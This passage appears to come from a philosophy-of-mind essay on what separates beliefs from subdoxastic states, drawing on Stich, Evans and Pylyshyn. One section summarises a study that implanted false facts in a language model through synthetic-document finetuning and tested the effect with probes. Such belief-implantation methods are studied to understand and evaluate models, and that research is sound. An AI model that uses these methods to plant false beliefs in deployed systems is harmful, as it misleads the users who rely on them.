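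Stored grammar and the registered difference between the eyes' images clearly lack this mark. The case of the enlarged pupils is less clear, because some of the men might have noticed them if Hess had asked. Stich compares this with asking a woman for her mother's maiden name, which brings to mind a belief she already had. Asking the men about the pupils would instead start a process that forms a new belief. Stich uses his second mark to explain why the two cases differ.

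Stich's criterion is inferential integration. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A man who believes that both the pupils and the earlobes are larger in one photograph of a woman than in another may conclude that several of her features are larger in that photograph. One of Hess's subjects who had noticed only the earlobes would be unlikely to draw this conclusion, although he also carried information about the pupils. That information could influence how attractive he found her, but not much else. Stich calls such a state inferentially isolated, meaning that it can take part in only a few kinds of inference.

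Isolation also limits what can produce the state. A person can come to believe that a dot is displaced on the left retina by reading an instrument or trusting a scientist. Almost any other belief could lead to this one by inference, given a further belief that connects the two. But probably no belief could lead by inference to the corresponding state of the visual system. Pylyshyn's notion of cognitive penetrability concerns whether beliefs can alter a process in this way.

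### The linguist and the speaker

Stich's best example compares two people who carry the same information in different ways. Let *r* be a rule of English grammar that conflicts with the theories of the linguist Noam Chomsky. The inference is:

1. If *r* holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken.
2. *r* holds.
3. Therefore, Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

A linguist who believes both premises is likely to draw the conclusion. A competent speaker who has read about the dispute might believe the first premise but have no opinion about the second, *r*. Her language mechanism stores *r* and uses it whenever she listens to English, yet she does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that, if asked, she would say she did not know. The linguist would draw the conclusion even if his belief in *r* were false, so the truth of that belief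 doesn't explain the difference between them.

The example works well because both people have the first premise, can reason from a conditional, and carry the information that *r* holds. They differ in whether they can combine that information with the first premise. The same difference would appear if they both believed that no grammatical rule has a certain feature, and *r* had that feature. The linguist could infer that the generalisation was false, but the speaker could not do so just by storing *r*.

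A single failed inference may have another explanation, however. *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky, 2007), a paper on the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states, describes an objection by the philosopher Mark Richard. Suppose a man believes that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, and that Clemens is asleep. He won't expect trouble unless he knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens's pen name. Both states are still beliefs, but they fail to combine because they represent the same man in different ways. The speaker's stored rule may likewise differ in form from the rule that the first premise mentions.

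The man's failure is easier to repair than the speaker's. He needs only to hear that Twain is Clemens, and can then use his own belief about who is asleep. The speaker would have to learn *r* itself, or work it out by noticing which sentences sound right to her, much as linguists do. In working it out, she would use beliefs that the stored rule had caused, but would not use the rule directly. Richard uses such chains to argue that subdoxastic states are promiscuous too, since they cause beliefs that can then lead to beliefs on any subject. Stich's contrast still holds if it concerns direct use. The registered difference between the eyes' images leads directly only to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other visual features, even if those beliefs then lead to others.

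### Whether taking part in inference makes a state a belief

In his book *Thought* (1973), the philosopher Gilbert Harman gives an argument that would abolish the distinction. People use cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture to judge how far away things are. Harman describes this as inference and traces it back to the stimulation of the retina, since even the way things look depends on earlier processing. He adds that a perceiver uses these stimulations as people use beliefs in inference, which is a reason to say that the perceiver believes them. If only beliefs can enter inference, then every state in the chain from the retina onwards is a belief.

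Stich largely accepts that perception involves inference. He thinks this is an empirical question about whether perceptual processes resemble ordinary reasoning, not about whether the word "inference" sounds natural. But he rejects the premise that inference relates only beliefs. He concludes that if the visual system does make inferences, inference also relates states that are not beliefs.

The linguist and the speaker differ in what they can do with *r*, however we use the word "belief". Harman stretches the word to keep a principle about inference, which Stich gives up to keep the word's ordinary use. If everyone adopted Harman's usage, psychologists would need a new word for the states that people can report and use freely.

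Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver believes. Most people know nothing about their retinas, so he doesn't want to credit them with beliefs about retinal stimulation. He suggests instead that the stimulations are themselves beliefs, and that it may be impossible to put their content into words. Stich replies that this concedes an important difference between these states and ordinary beliefs. Stich sees no difficulty in stating the content, since a state can represent the displacement of a dot on the retina without the person believing anything about retinas.

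If Stich is right, evidence that an animal's senses perform something like inference is not by itself evidence that the animal has beliefs. An observer also has to find out what purposes the animal can use the results for.

### Beliefs at the service of many projects

The philosopher Gareth Evans drew a similar distinction in 1981, with more emphasis on goals. Wright (1986) describes Evans's example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A rat that gets sick after eating a certain food then avoids it, and people might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief may also avoid the food, but she may instead keep it away from her family, or feed it to them if she wants to be rid of them. She may take a little more each day to build up resistance, take a large dose to kill herself, or take a small one to get out of an obligation.

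The rat in the example has only one relevant goal, avoiding distress, and only one way of acting on what it has learned. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food once made it ill and that it now avoids that food. According to Wright, an explanation by beliefs and goals would become attractive if the rat carried the food to a place where an aggressor usually fed, kept its young from eating it and put some in the experimenter's tea.

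Evans was mainly interested in what speakers know about their language. *Believe It or Not* (Thompson, 2016) quotes him as writing that such information is "not even potentially at the service of any other project". Stich's example of the linguist varied only how a person held a piece of information. Evans also varies the person's goals, and the same belief can then lead to opposite actions. Someone who wants to stay well avoids poison, and someone who wants to harm a rival fetches it, whereas a learned aversion does not reverse when the person's goal changes.

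John Campbell objects that some beliefs serve few projects. A reader who knows the plot of Dickens's *Bleak House*, for example, may have little use for that knowledge. Wright answers that the number of projects doesn't matter, because the reader's behaviour would still vary with her other beliefs and goals. She might tell a friend how the novel ends, lie about it or say nothing.

In a 1982 book, Evans added a condition on thought that he called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* that they have an idea of. For example, a child who can think that the river is deep and that the pond is frozen must also be able to think that the river is frozen and that the pond is deep. The constraint is about which thoughts a thinker can have, whereas promiscuity is about how one thought can lead to another.

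Martin Davies argued that this constraint explains Stich's two marks. Skidelsky describes the argument but disagrees with him. On Davies's view, beliefs consist of concepts that the thinker can recombine, while subdoxastic states can carry information without the thinker having the concepts needed to express it. For example, a viewer of Julesz's dots may have no concept of a difference between retinal images, so she can't think that any object produces such a difference, even though her visual system registers one.

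Philosophers disagree about how general thought has to be. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the generality constraint and for a weaker one. Tests on animals need only a modest version. If a monkey can represent a leopard by the stream and a snake by the rocks, it should also be able to represent a snake by the stream, but it need not be able to combine every idea it has with every other.

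### A procedure for testing breadth of use

Stich's and Evans's points suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose a fact that the system has picked up, and confirm that it affects behaviour in at least one task.
2. List other tasks that the fact bears on but that have little else in common. Include one in which a different goal should reverse the behaviour.
3. Supply the missing premises for each task separately, and check that the system has them.
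4. Present each task for the first time, and compare the system's behaviour with that of a similar system that has the other premises but not the fact.

Suppose an ape has fallen ill after eating some blue berries. The table compares what it should do if it believes the berries are poisonous with what it should do if it has only acquired an aversion to eating them.

| Task | Further premise or goal | With the belief | With only an aversion |
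|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing its own meal | It wants to stay well | Leaves the berries | Leaves the berries |
| Caring for its infant | The infant eats whatever is within reach | Moves the berries away | Ignores them |
| Dealing with a rival that steals its food | It wants the rival to stop | Leaves berries for the rival | Leaves no berries on purpose |
| Watching a stranger eat the berries | Poison makes others ill too | Expects the stranger to fall ill | Expects nothing in particular |

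The first task cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the usual evidence that an animal avoids a food is only weak evidence of belief. The second is better, but an ape that finds the berries disgusting might push them away from its infant simply to get rid of them. Leaving them for the rival is more informative, because the ape would have to handle something it normally avoids. In general, a good task is one that the ape could not solve using a feeling or belief that the hidden state has already caused.

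The ape's first attempts matter most, because an ape that learns over fifty trials to leave berries for its rival may have acquired a second special-purpose mechanism. The comparison in the fourth step matters because an ape might leave food for rivals whether or not it thinks the food is poisonous.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The ape may not want to harm the rival, or may not realise that the rival will return. Even if it has the goal and the information it needs, it may not think of the berries at the right moment, as can happen with people too.

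### When people fail to combine their beliefs

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes a friend who was watching a film at home when a thunderstorm cut off the power. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. The friend knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but did not use this knowledge when deciding what to do.

In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* when asked, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says yes at once. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In Marley-Payne's example, many people can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "-eny", yet all of them can spell "deny".

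Marley-Payne rejects "strong integration", the requirement that each belief be integrated with all the others, because few people would have any beliefs if each had to combine with every other whenever they were relevant. But Stich did not require strong integration. He wrote about potential inferences, and he accepted that people fail to draw many valid conclusions and may be psychologically unable to draw some of them.

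A reminder can often distinguish a belief that someone has failed to use from an isolated state. If asked what a computer runs on, Egan's friend would probably have stopped on the stairs. That question doesn't say that the power is out or that computers need electricity, so the friend would have had to supply both facts. No such reminder would let the speaker in Stich's example use her stored grammatical rule. After a failure, researchers could therefore repeat the task with a cue that draws attention to the fact without stating it. The cue must not let the system learn the fact afresh, as a question about pupils might have done with Hess's subjects.

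Egan, Lewis and others explain these cases by supposing that belief is fragmented, meaning that a person has several bodies of belief and different ones guide behaviour in different circumstances. On this view, the friend's beliefs about electricity were inactive while the friend was deciding what to do next, and became active when the computer would not start. Information can therefore count as belief even if it is available for only some purposes.

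Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, replies that talk of fragments redescribes the behaviour without explaining it. Psychologists divide memory into systems, but Norby doubts that these could be the fragments. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what they know about octopuses but not of what they know about spiders, even though a single system probably stores both. Norby also argues that a theorist can't explain Egan's case just by saying that a belief guides behaviour when its fragment is active, because calling a fragment active only means that its beliefs are guiding behaviour.

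Norby also objects that fragmented belief becomes too easy to have. Suppose you say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that the tooth isn't gold, but I don't correct you, and I talk as if it were. I then behave in some circumstances as though the tooth were gold, which seems to be all that a fragmented belief requires, but I don't believe that it is.

If researchers could explain any failure by an inactive fragment, they could never find that a state was isolated. They could even call the speaker's grammatical rule a belief that is active only when she uses language. To avoid this, they have to say in advance which cue will make the information available, and then show that with the cue the information serves several unrelated tasks. Norby does not object to discovering such conditions, and denies only that fragments add anything to them. The gold tooth example shows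 why researchers also need a wide range of tasks, since I would stop treating the tooth as gold as soon as the conversation ended, or if a dentist asked me about it.

### Degrees of integration, and marks that separate

As Thompson stresses, Stich presents integration as a matter of degree. Subdoxastic states have a "comparatively limited range" of inferences, but Stich does not say how wide the range must be for a state to count as a belief. Marley-Payne proposes weak integration, which requires only that a belief be integrated with a sufficient number of others. The boundary remains vague, but the criterion is still useful because some cases are clear wherever the boundary is drawn. Stored grammar serves one or two purposes, while the linguist's belief serves indefinitely many.

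Marley-Payne uses weak integration to argue that some states that people cannot report are beliefs. In one of his examples, Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work has closed. He tells everyone that he will take the long way round, but then sets off on the old route. Ben brings his dry cleaning because the old route passes the cleaner's, and he changes course for the deli if he wants a bagel, so the state behind his mistake isn't a rigid habit.

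Another example is a rally from the 2006 Wimbledon final. Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line, which kept Rafael Nadal on that side of the court, then two hard shots to the other side. Nadal returned a weak, short ball, and Federer won the point with a sharply angled shot. To play like this, Federer had to combine what he knew about Nadal's speed with what he could see of Nadal's position and the ball. Marley-Payne argues that the rally was too fast for conscious deliberation.

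These cases suggest that information can be well integrated even when a person can't report it. But Federer used the information to win a point at tennis, which is one project in Evans's sense, so the example is weaker evidence for belief than Marley-Payne takes it to be. The evidence would be stronger if Federer could use the same information just as quickly to lose a point convincingly.

People may also have conscious access to a state that isn't integrated with their beliefs. Davies imagined a subdoxastic state that caused a conscious sensation, perhaps a pricking, whenever it had a certain content. The sensation would not turn the state into a belief. Skidelsky objects that the case is about experiences, which can occur without belief, as when someone doesn't trust an optical illusion. Even so, a state can clearly cause a conscious experience without being available for general reasoning.

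Stich asked why his two marks go together, but had only a hunch that some common mechanism explained it. If they can occur separately, integration is the only one that an ape's behaviour can easily reveal, because an ape can't report its beliefs. A language model, by contrast, can produce a report on almost any subject, so a correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence about how it uses the information elsewhere.

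### False facts in a language model

The first step of the procedure is easy with a language model, because researchers can give it a false fact and then look for the effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the standard temperature is 350°F).

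They compared three methods. Prompting, the simplest, began each conversation with a block of text that presented the false fact as true. Mechanistic editing changed selected numbers inside the model to replace one association with another. For synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama on these and the same number of ordinary web pages.

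Slocum and colleagues gave the model three kinds of task to measure how widely it used each fact. Some were practical, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others were questions about consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The rest required rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model classified each response as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded responses that did not clearly fit either.

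Prompting the model and training it on documents both led it to use most of the false facts in these tasks. Mechanistic editing did not, and it often changed only one consequence of a fact, as one would expect of an isolated state.

The number of different prompts used to generate the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on the distant tasks. So two models can give the same answer to a direct question and differ greatly in how widely they use the information, much like Stich's linguist and speaker. Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with what it has already learned. Varied documents may also mention more of the consequences that the tasks test, in which case the model would need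 to infer less. The best evidence against this comes from the practical tasks, such as writing software, which are very unlike the articles about cakes used in training.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the model. In one test, they told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most absurd facts, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. When the researchers used the same method on a model that reasons at length before answering, asking it to think for longer made little difference.

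Stich's criterion does not require a belief to survive such challenges. A person who gives up a view after hearing a good argument did believe it, and a model told that its training was faulty likewise has a reason to reconsider. But the prompting results are relevant to Norby's problem, because the prompted model used the false fact in many tasks and then dropped it when playing along no longer suited the conversation, as a speaker would with the man's gold tooth. Wide use of a fact within one setting may therefore be only acceptance rather than belief.

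A further experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false fact was true. When they later removed the instruction, the models no longer treated the fact as true. By contrast, a notice at the top of every training document saying that its content was false made little difference, except for the most absurd facts. Pretence and belief can therefore produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour once the reason to pretend is gone.

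In the third group of tests, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. After the model had been prompted or trained on documents, the probes generally classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false. The most absurd falsehoods were again the main exception. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including three out of five false events from before the model's training data ended. The probes may have picked up quirks of the artificial documents, such as how often they mention surprise, so the model does not necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that they detect.

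The hardest case to classify is a false law of gravity. Doubling the distance between two objects actually reduces the gravitational force between them to a quarter. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity followed an inverse cube law, which would reduce the force to an eighth. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and beliefs of this kind also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers gave the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false.

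The request's invitation to look for an error can't fully explain the result, because models with more plausible false facts received the same invitation and typically missed the error. The model seems to have kept the correct law and used one or the other depending on the task. Egan could describe this as two fragments, and Norby would reply that the description doesn't explain which law the model will use next. The false law has far more uses than a stored rule of grammar, but the model doesn't use it in a task to which it is directly relevant. To find out whether the model is like Egan's friend on the stairs, researchers could have it solve a problem with the false law and criticise the law in the same conversation, and then give it another problem. If it had merely failed to connect the two, it should notice the conflict and change its next calculation.

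## Testing whether behaviour follows what the system believes: Pylyshyn's criterion

Pylyshyn's test is to change what the system believes while keeping the task the same, rather than following one piece of information through many tasks, as Stich does. If the response changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief, beliefs were helping to produce it. Pylyshyn based this test on an argument about what an explanation without beliefs would miss.

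### Regularities that need beliefs and goals

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) illustrates this argument with people who phone for help because they believe there is an emergency. One caller may have seen a car hit a pole, another may smell smoke, and another may have read a note from a frightened neighbour. One dials on an old telephone, while another taps a screen or asks a passer-by to ring. Nothing physical distinguishes these sights, smells and marks on paper from others that lead nobody to phone, and the callers' movements have just as little in common. A physiologist who knew enough could explain each call separately, but the list of explanations would be endless and would not cover the next caller. A single rule covers them all: people tend to phone if they believe that there is an emergency, want help to come and believe that phoning will bring it.

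This is a rationality-based generalisation, because an observer can state it only by saying that people do what makes sense given their beliefs and goals. Pylyshyn's general form is that someone who wants G and believes they cannot get it without doing A will tend to do A, other things being equal. Bennett's unity condition rests on a similar argument, but Pylyshyn puts more weight on what people would do if their beliefs were different. For example, someone who saw the same crash but noticed the film crew, or thought an ambulance was already on its way, would walk on.

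Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, applies this to the audience at his own lecture. They came because they believed there would be a talk in that room at that time. They would have stayed away if they had heard that the speaker was delayed, that the announcement was a practical joke or that there was a bomb scare. He adds that even behaviourists, who deny that psychology needs meanings, rely on them when they put up a poster offering money to volunteers. A poster with different wording but the same offer would attract the same people. The thing people believe in does not have to exist. In legend, King Arthur's knights rode out to find the Holy Grail, and the explanation of their journey has to mention the Grail whether or not it existed.

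The argument depends on the situations forming an open-ended class. They obviously do for people, who can learn of an emergency in any language, but this is not obvious for most animals. If an animal flees only from three shapes and one call, a list of those four triggers explains its behaviour as well as a belief about danger would.

### Trying physics first

Pylyshyn would first try to explain a regularity in behaviour by physics or biology. If that fails, he would look at the program, meaning the steps by which the system processes symbols. He would appeal to beliefs and goals only if the program doesn't explain the regularity either.

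Pylyshyn uses a calculator to show that one device can call for different kinds of explanation. Faint printing has a physical explanation, such as a worn part. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, the method it uses explains the difference. But to explain why pressing a certain key produces the square root of whatever number the user has entered, we have to say what the symbols stand for.

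Pylyshyn calls the first step an application of Occam's razor, and says that it prevents people from ascribing beliefs to streams, rocks and thermostats. A stream flows round every hill to the sea, but gravity and the shape of the land explain each turn, so a belief about the sea would explain nothing more. Here the simpler explanation is the one with fewer kinds of principle. Pylyshyn's argument about emergencies relies on a different measure, the number of separate rules. He can use both without contradiction because the razor applies only when other things are equal, and a physical explanation that misses the regularity isn't equal to one that captures it.

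The thermostat is a harder case than he suggests. Physics explains any particular thermostat, but some contain a bending metal strip and others a microchip, so "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" doesn't describe a single physical mechanism. An account of thermostats in general therefore needs more than physics, according to the argument from lost generalisations. Thermostats pass this first step towards qualifying as believers, but fail the second because they don't meet Bennett's condition for beliefs.

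Pylyshyn's three levels correspond to the device, symbol and knowledge levels that the computer scientist Allen Newell described in 1982. In a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary*, Newell explained that an observer who treats a system at the knowledge level credits it with some knowledge and some goals, then predicts that it will do whatever it can to attain those goals, as far as its knowledge indicates. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Pylyshyn would replace "knowledge" with "belief", since people act on false beliefs in the same way as on true ones. Unlike Dennett, he holds that a system can behave like this only because physical symbols inside it encode what it believes.

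LibreTexts doubts that researchers who build computer models keep the top two levels apart. If a programmer writes the rules for handling symbols so that true statements always lead to true statements, the behaviour of a machine that follows them will make sense without any further principle of rationality. That seems right for a single machine whose program is known, but two calculators with quite different programs may both print square roots, and a description of either program would miss what they share. The internal processes of two people who phone for an ambulance probably differ at least as much as those programs do.

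### Functional architecture and the test

Beliefs can't explain everything a system does, because something in the system must store beliefs, retrieve them and combine them. Pylyshyn calls the fixed basic operations that do this the functional architecture. These operations must be explainable without appealing to beliefs or goals. A theorist who included "find the winning move" as a basic operation in a model of a chess player would be assuming the intelligence that the model was meant to explain.

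A pattern of behaviour may come from a system's architecture or from what the system represents, and the pattern alone is not enough to tell which. Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends out electrical pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer sequence. An engineer would not find a circuit responsible for this, because the box is transmitting English words in Morse code. Two short pulses stand for *i*, one for *e* and the longer sequence for *c*, so the pattern is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box transmitted French words, the pattern would vanish without any change in the wiring.

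Pylyshyn's 1980 article *Computation and cognition* turned this idea into a test. A process is cognitively penetrable if changing the system's beliefs or goals changes how it behaves in a rationally explicable way. The functional architecture must be impenetrable, because if it shifted with every new belief, it could not serve as the fixed background that explains how beliefs change behaviour. It may still change for other reasons, including growth, illness and long practice. Alcohol, for example, slows people's reactions, but not because anything they have learned gives them a reason to react more slowly.

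In the sentence "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it," most readers take "he" to be John. If they learn that John is blind and that Fred reads to him, they may take "he" to be Fred. The new interpretation makes sense given the new belief, so working out what a pronoun refers to is penetrable, even though readers are seldom aware of reasoning about it.

To apply the test, an observer has to separate a message's content from its physical form. Suppose an office worker leaves the building whenever the fire bell rings. She may leave because she believes there is a fire and wants to be safe, or the sound may directly trigger her response, as the red light did for Otto after he had drilled his list of responses.

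| What changes | Example | If she acts on a belief | If the sound is the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form, but not the content | A colleague silently writes "fire" on a pad | Leaves | Stays |
| The content, but not the form | The bell rings just when a notice said that there would be a test | Stays | Leaves |
| The goal | She has to fetch a child from an upper floor | Goes upstairs | Leaves |

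In each case the observer can work out from the content of the belief how the response should change. This makes the test stricter than checking whether the response is flexible, since a response can also vary because of tiredness or chance.

Besides penetrability, response times can provide evidence about the architecture. Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few letters and then say whether a new letter was among them. Their response time rose steadily with the number of letters memorised, which suggests that they checked the letters one by one. An operation that takes longer with a longer list probably consists of smaller steps, so it isn't basic. But it need not involve beliefs about the letters' meaning, so showing that a process has many steps doesn't establish that it belongs at the level of beliefs and goals.

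### Scanning a mental image

The best-known use of the test concerns mental images. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, reported four experiments on how long people take to move their attention across an image. In the most famous one, people memorised a map of an island, pictured it and concentrated on one place. The experimenter then named a second place, and they pressed a button when they could "see" it. People took longer when the two places were further apart on the map, regardless of how many other things lay in between. They also took longer to scan images that seemed larger to them.

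Kosslyn concluded that images are like pictures, in which greater distances on the map correspond to greater distances in the representation. On this view, scanning time reveals part of the functional architecture. Pylyshyn thinks images could be more like descriptions, in which "the beach is far from the church" takes up no more room than "the beach is near the church". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Imagery* reports that this disagreement about format dominated a phase of imagery research.

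Pylyshyn attributes the scanning times to tacit knowledge, which people can use even if they cannot state it. They know roughly what it would be like to look from one place to another on a real map, including that longer distances take longer to cross. When an experimenter asks them to imagine looking, they reproduce what they know. In *Mental imagery* (2002), Pylyshyn compares this with imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If the imagined performance did not take about a minute, we would naturally conclude that the person had not done what the experimenter asked.

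In a simpler example, someone who pictures a yellow filter sliding over a blue one may "see" green where they overlap. But people who don't know how filters combine usually get the colour wrong, and anyone can picture the overlap as orange if they like. This suggests that the green doesn't come from the way the mind mixes colours. If teaching people how filters combine changes what they picture, the result depends on belief.

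To find out whether scanning times depend on belief too, Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each place. As each light came on, another went off. They then asked people to imagine the map and press a button when they could "see" each new light. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people concentrated on one place on an imagined map and then gave its compass direction as seen from a second place. They had to attend to the second place to answer, but again distance had no effect on how long they took.

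Kosslyn replied that tacit knowledge could not explain all the evidence, and that it was unclear what theory Pylyshyn was proposing instead. The best support for the first point comes from a task that Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker devised in 1982. Nobody mentions images in this task. People see a few dots, which disappear. An arrow then appears, and they say whether it points to where one of the dots had been. They take longer when the dot was further from the arrow. People asked to predict the results expected this, but they did not expect answers to be slow at the shortest distance too. Pylyshyn attributed these slow answers to something else, perhaps crowding when the arrow and the dot were close together. Kosslyn's laboratory later arranged the arrows so that crowding could not explain the increase with distance, and still found the increase. People who scanned quickly while the dots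 were in view also tended to scan quickly from memory.

The arrow task is better evidence for Kosslyn than the map, because no instruction invites people to act out a journey. But it doesn't show that images are pictures, since shifting attention over a remembered layout may take time whatever the format of the memory. Pylyshyn accepts that some of these effects may come from the visual system or from memory instead of from knowledge. His own experiments show that people who imagine a map don't have to take longer over longer distances, but not that the usual increase comes from knowledge alone. His alternative is that images use the same kind of representation as other thinking, though he calls this a null hypothesis and admits that in his "heart of hearts" he does not believe it.

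### Illusions that survive the truth

Visual illusions give the opposite result. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, gives another example, the Ames room, a distorted room in which one person looks much bigger than another. Even someone who built the room sees the difference in size.

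In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained such cases by supposing that perception depends on encapsulated modules, which can use their own input and stored information but not what the rest of the mind knows. For instance, the visual module might treat lines that meet in certain ways as the edges of solid objects, even when the person knows they are ink on paper. Encapsulation limits what information can get into a module, whereas Stich's inferential isolation mostly concerns where information can go once the system has it. An encapsulated module can still produce a result that the person can use for any purpose.

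The illusion also shows why one impenetrable response is poor evidence that a system has no beliefs. If an experimenter asks which line looks longer, a person who has measured the lines gives the same answer as she did before measuring them. If the experimenter offers a prize for correctly saying whether the lines are the same length, she says that they are. Measuring the lines changed her belief but not how they look to her. An observer who recorded only her first response might conclude that she had learned nothing.

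A large body of earlier evidence seemed to show that beliefs and wishes affect perception. In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others reported that poor children overestimated the size of coins more than rich children did, and that people needed a longer look to recognise an impossible playing card, such as a black ace of hearts. Pylyshyn accepts that what people take themselves to be seeing depends on what they know, but he thinks beliefs act only by directing attention before the main visual processing starts and by affecting how people identify the result. The stage between, which he calls early vision, works out the shapes and positions of surfaces and is impenetrable. On this account, people may see the black ace accurately but hesitate over what to call it.

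Researchers still dispute whether belief alters perception itself. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that none of the many experiments reporting such effects was convincing. One problem is that people may change their judgement, or try to please the experimenter, without seeing anything differently. For example, in earlier experiments, volunteers wearing a heavy backpack judged slopes to be steeper. When Frank Durgin and colleagues told some volunteers that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity, the effect disappeared. The weight was the same, so the earlier volunteers had probably guessed what the backpack was for and answered accordingly.

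Other researchers think that the brain constantly predicts its input, so that expectation shapes perception at every stage. They can explain persistent illusions by saying that the visual system relies on old, general expectations that a newly learned fact does not change. An expectation that the person's knowledge can't revise is much like an assumption built into a module, so the two sides are closer than they may appear. Both accept that beliefs influence where people look and what they conclude, but they disagree about whether a particular belief can change how something looks when attention and judgement stay the same.

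### Which component changed, and imperfect reasoning

Pylyshyn discusses three difficulties in applying his test. One is that an experimenter can observe only the behaviour of the whole person, which everyone knows is penetrable. If new instructions change the result, they may have changed either the component under study or something else. Pylyshyn replies that any theory about the parts of a mental process faces this problem, and that psychologists have methods for separating the stages.

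That is a fair general answer, but the problem affects his own experiments with maps. People may have a scanning mechanism that takes longer over longer distances, but not have used it when Pylyshyn and Bannon asked them to imagine one light going off and another coming on. Similarly, a hotel guest who takes the stairs after hearing that the lift is busy has not changed the speed of the lift. To show that the mechanism itself is penetrable, researchers would have to keep people scanning while changing what they believe about how long it should take. Pylyshyn says that people can imagine scanning at any speed they like, which is relevant, but the experiments with lights and compass directions did not test this.

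The criterion is also hard to apply because people do not reason perfectly. They forget relevant beliefs, lose track of long arguments and cling to old opinions, so a process that depends on beliefs may fail to change when it should. Pylyshyn treats rationality as an idealisation and says that limits of memory and time interfere with it much as a power cut interferes with a computer program. He also accepts that some beliefs are hard to change just by telling people they are false. Impenetrability is therefore necessary for a process to belong to the architecture, but not sufficient.

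A sensible change in behaviour is therefore good evidence that beliefs are involved, but no change may mean that the process is fixed, that the person did not accept the new information or that they did not connect it with the task. The illusions are convincing evidence of a fixed process because researchers can rule out most of the other explanations. People who have measured the lines accept that they are equal and remain aware of it while they look.

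A researcher could explain away any result by saying that the person reasoned imperfectly, just as they could by saying that a fragment of belief was inactive. Appealing to imperfect reasoning is reasonable only if it leads to a further prediction, for example that the mistake will disappear when the person has more time or fewer things to remember.

### Beliefs that upset the stomach

The remaining difficulty is that beliefs affect processes that nobody thinks of as reasoning. Someone who learns that the tax authorities will audit her may secrete more stomach acid. Fear makes the heart beat faster, and people can learn to slow their heart rate with the help of a monitor. The philosopher Georges Rey pointed out that beliefs and goals can influence anything that humans have learned to tamper with, including the reproductive cycle of chickens. If all these processes count as penetrable, the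 test cannot distinguish behaviour that should be explained by beliefs and goals from behaviour that simpler mechanisms can explain.

Pylyshyn answers the stomach example by dividing the process into parts. News of an audit has no fixed effect on stomach acid. It would probably have no effect on someone who had kept perfect accounts, or who wrongly believed that audits awarded prizes for good bookkeeping. The news must first combine with other beliefs to produce a further state, such as a sense of threat, which then causes the acid through a fixed biological link. The reasoning that leads to the sense of threat is penetrable, but the link from threat to acid is not, and neither is the chemistry of digestion. Pylyshyn calls a fixed link between mental and physical states a transducer. The eye also contains transducers, which convert physical states into mental ones.

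The first half of this answer is persuasive because it predicts who will get an upset stomach and who won't. The second half is more speculative. Pylyshyn suggests, only as a possible explanation, that few mental states have such direct physical effects and that the last link is completely reliable. If a frightened person had no extra acid, he could say that fear was not quite the right state and look for another. To prevent this, researchers would need an independent way to identify the state, such as a pattern of brain activity or the person's own report.

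A farmer who believes that hens lay more when the days are long may leave a lamp on in winter to get more eggs. The farmer's belief explains why the lamp is on, but the hens respond to the light and would lay just as many eggs if someone had left it on by accident. Pylyshyn's own example is a robot that replaces faulty chips in its circuits with new ones from a storage bin. The robot's program cannot by itself explain how its circuits change, because that depends on which chips are in the bin.

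### Whether "the right sort" of influence is circular

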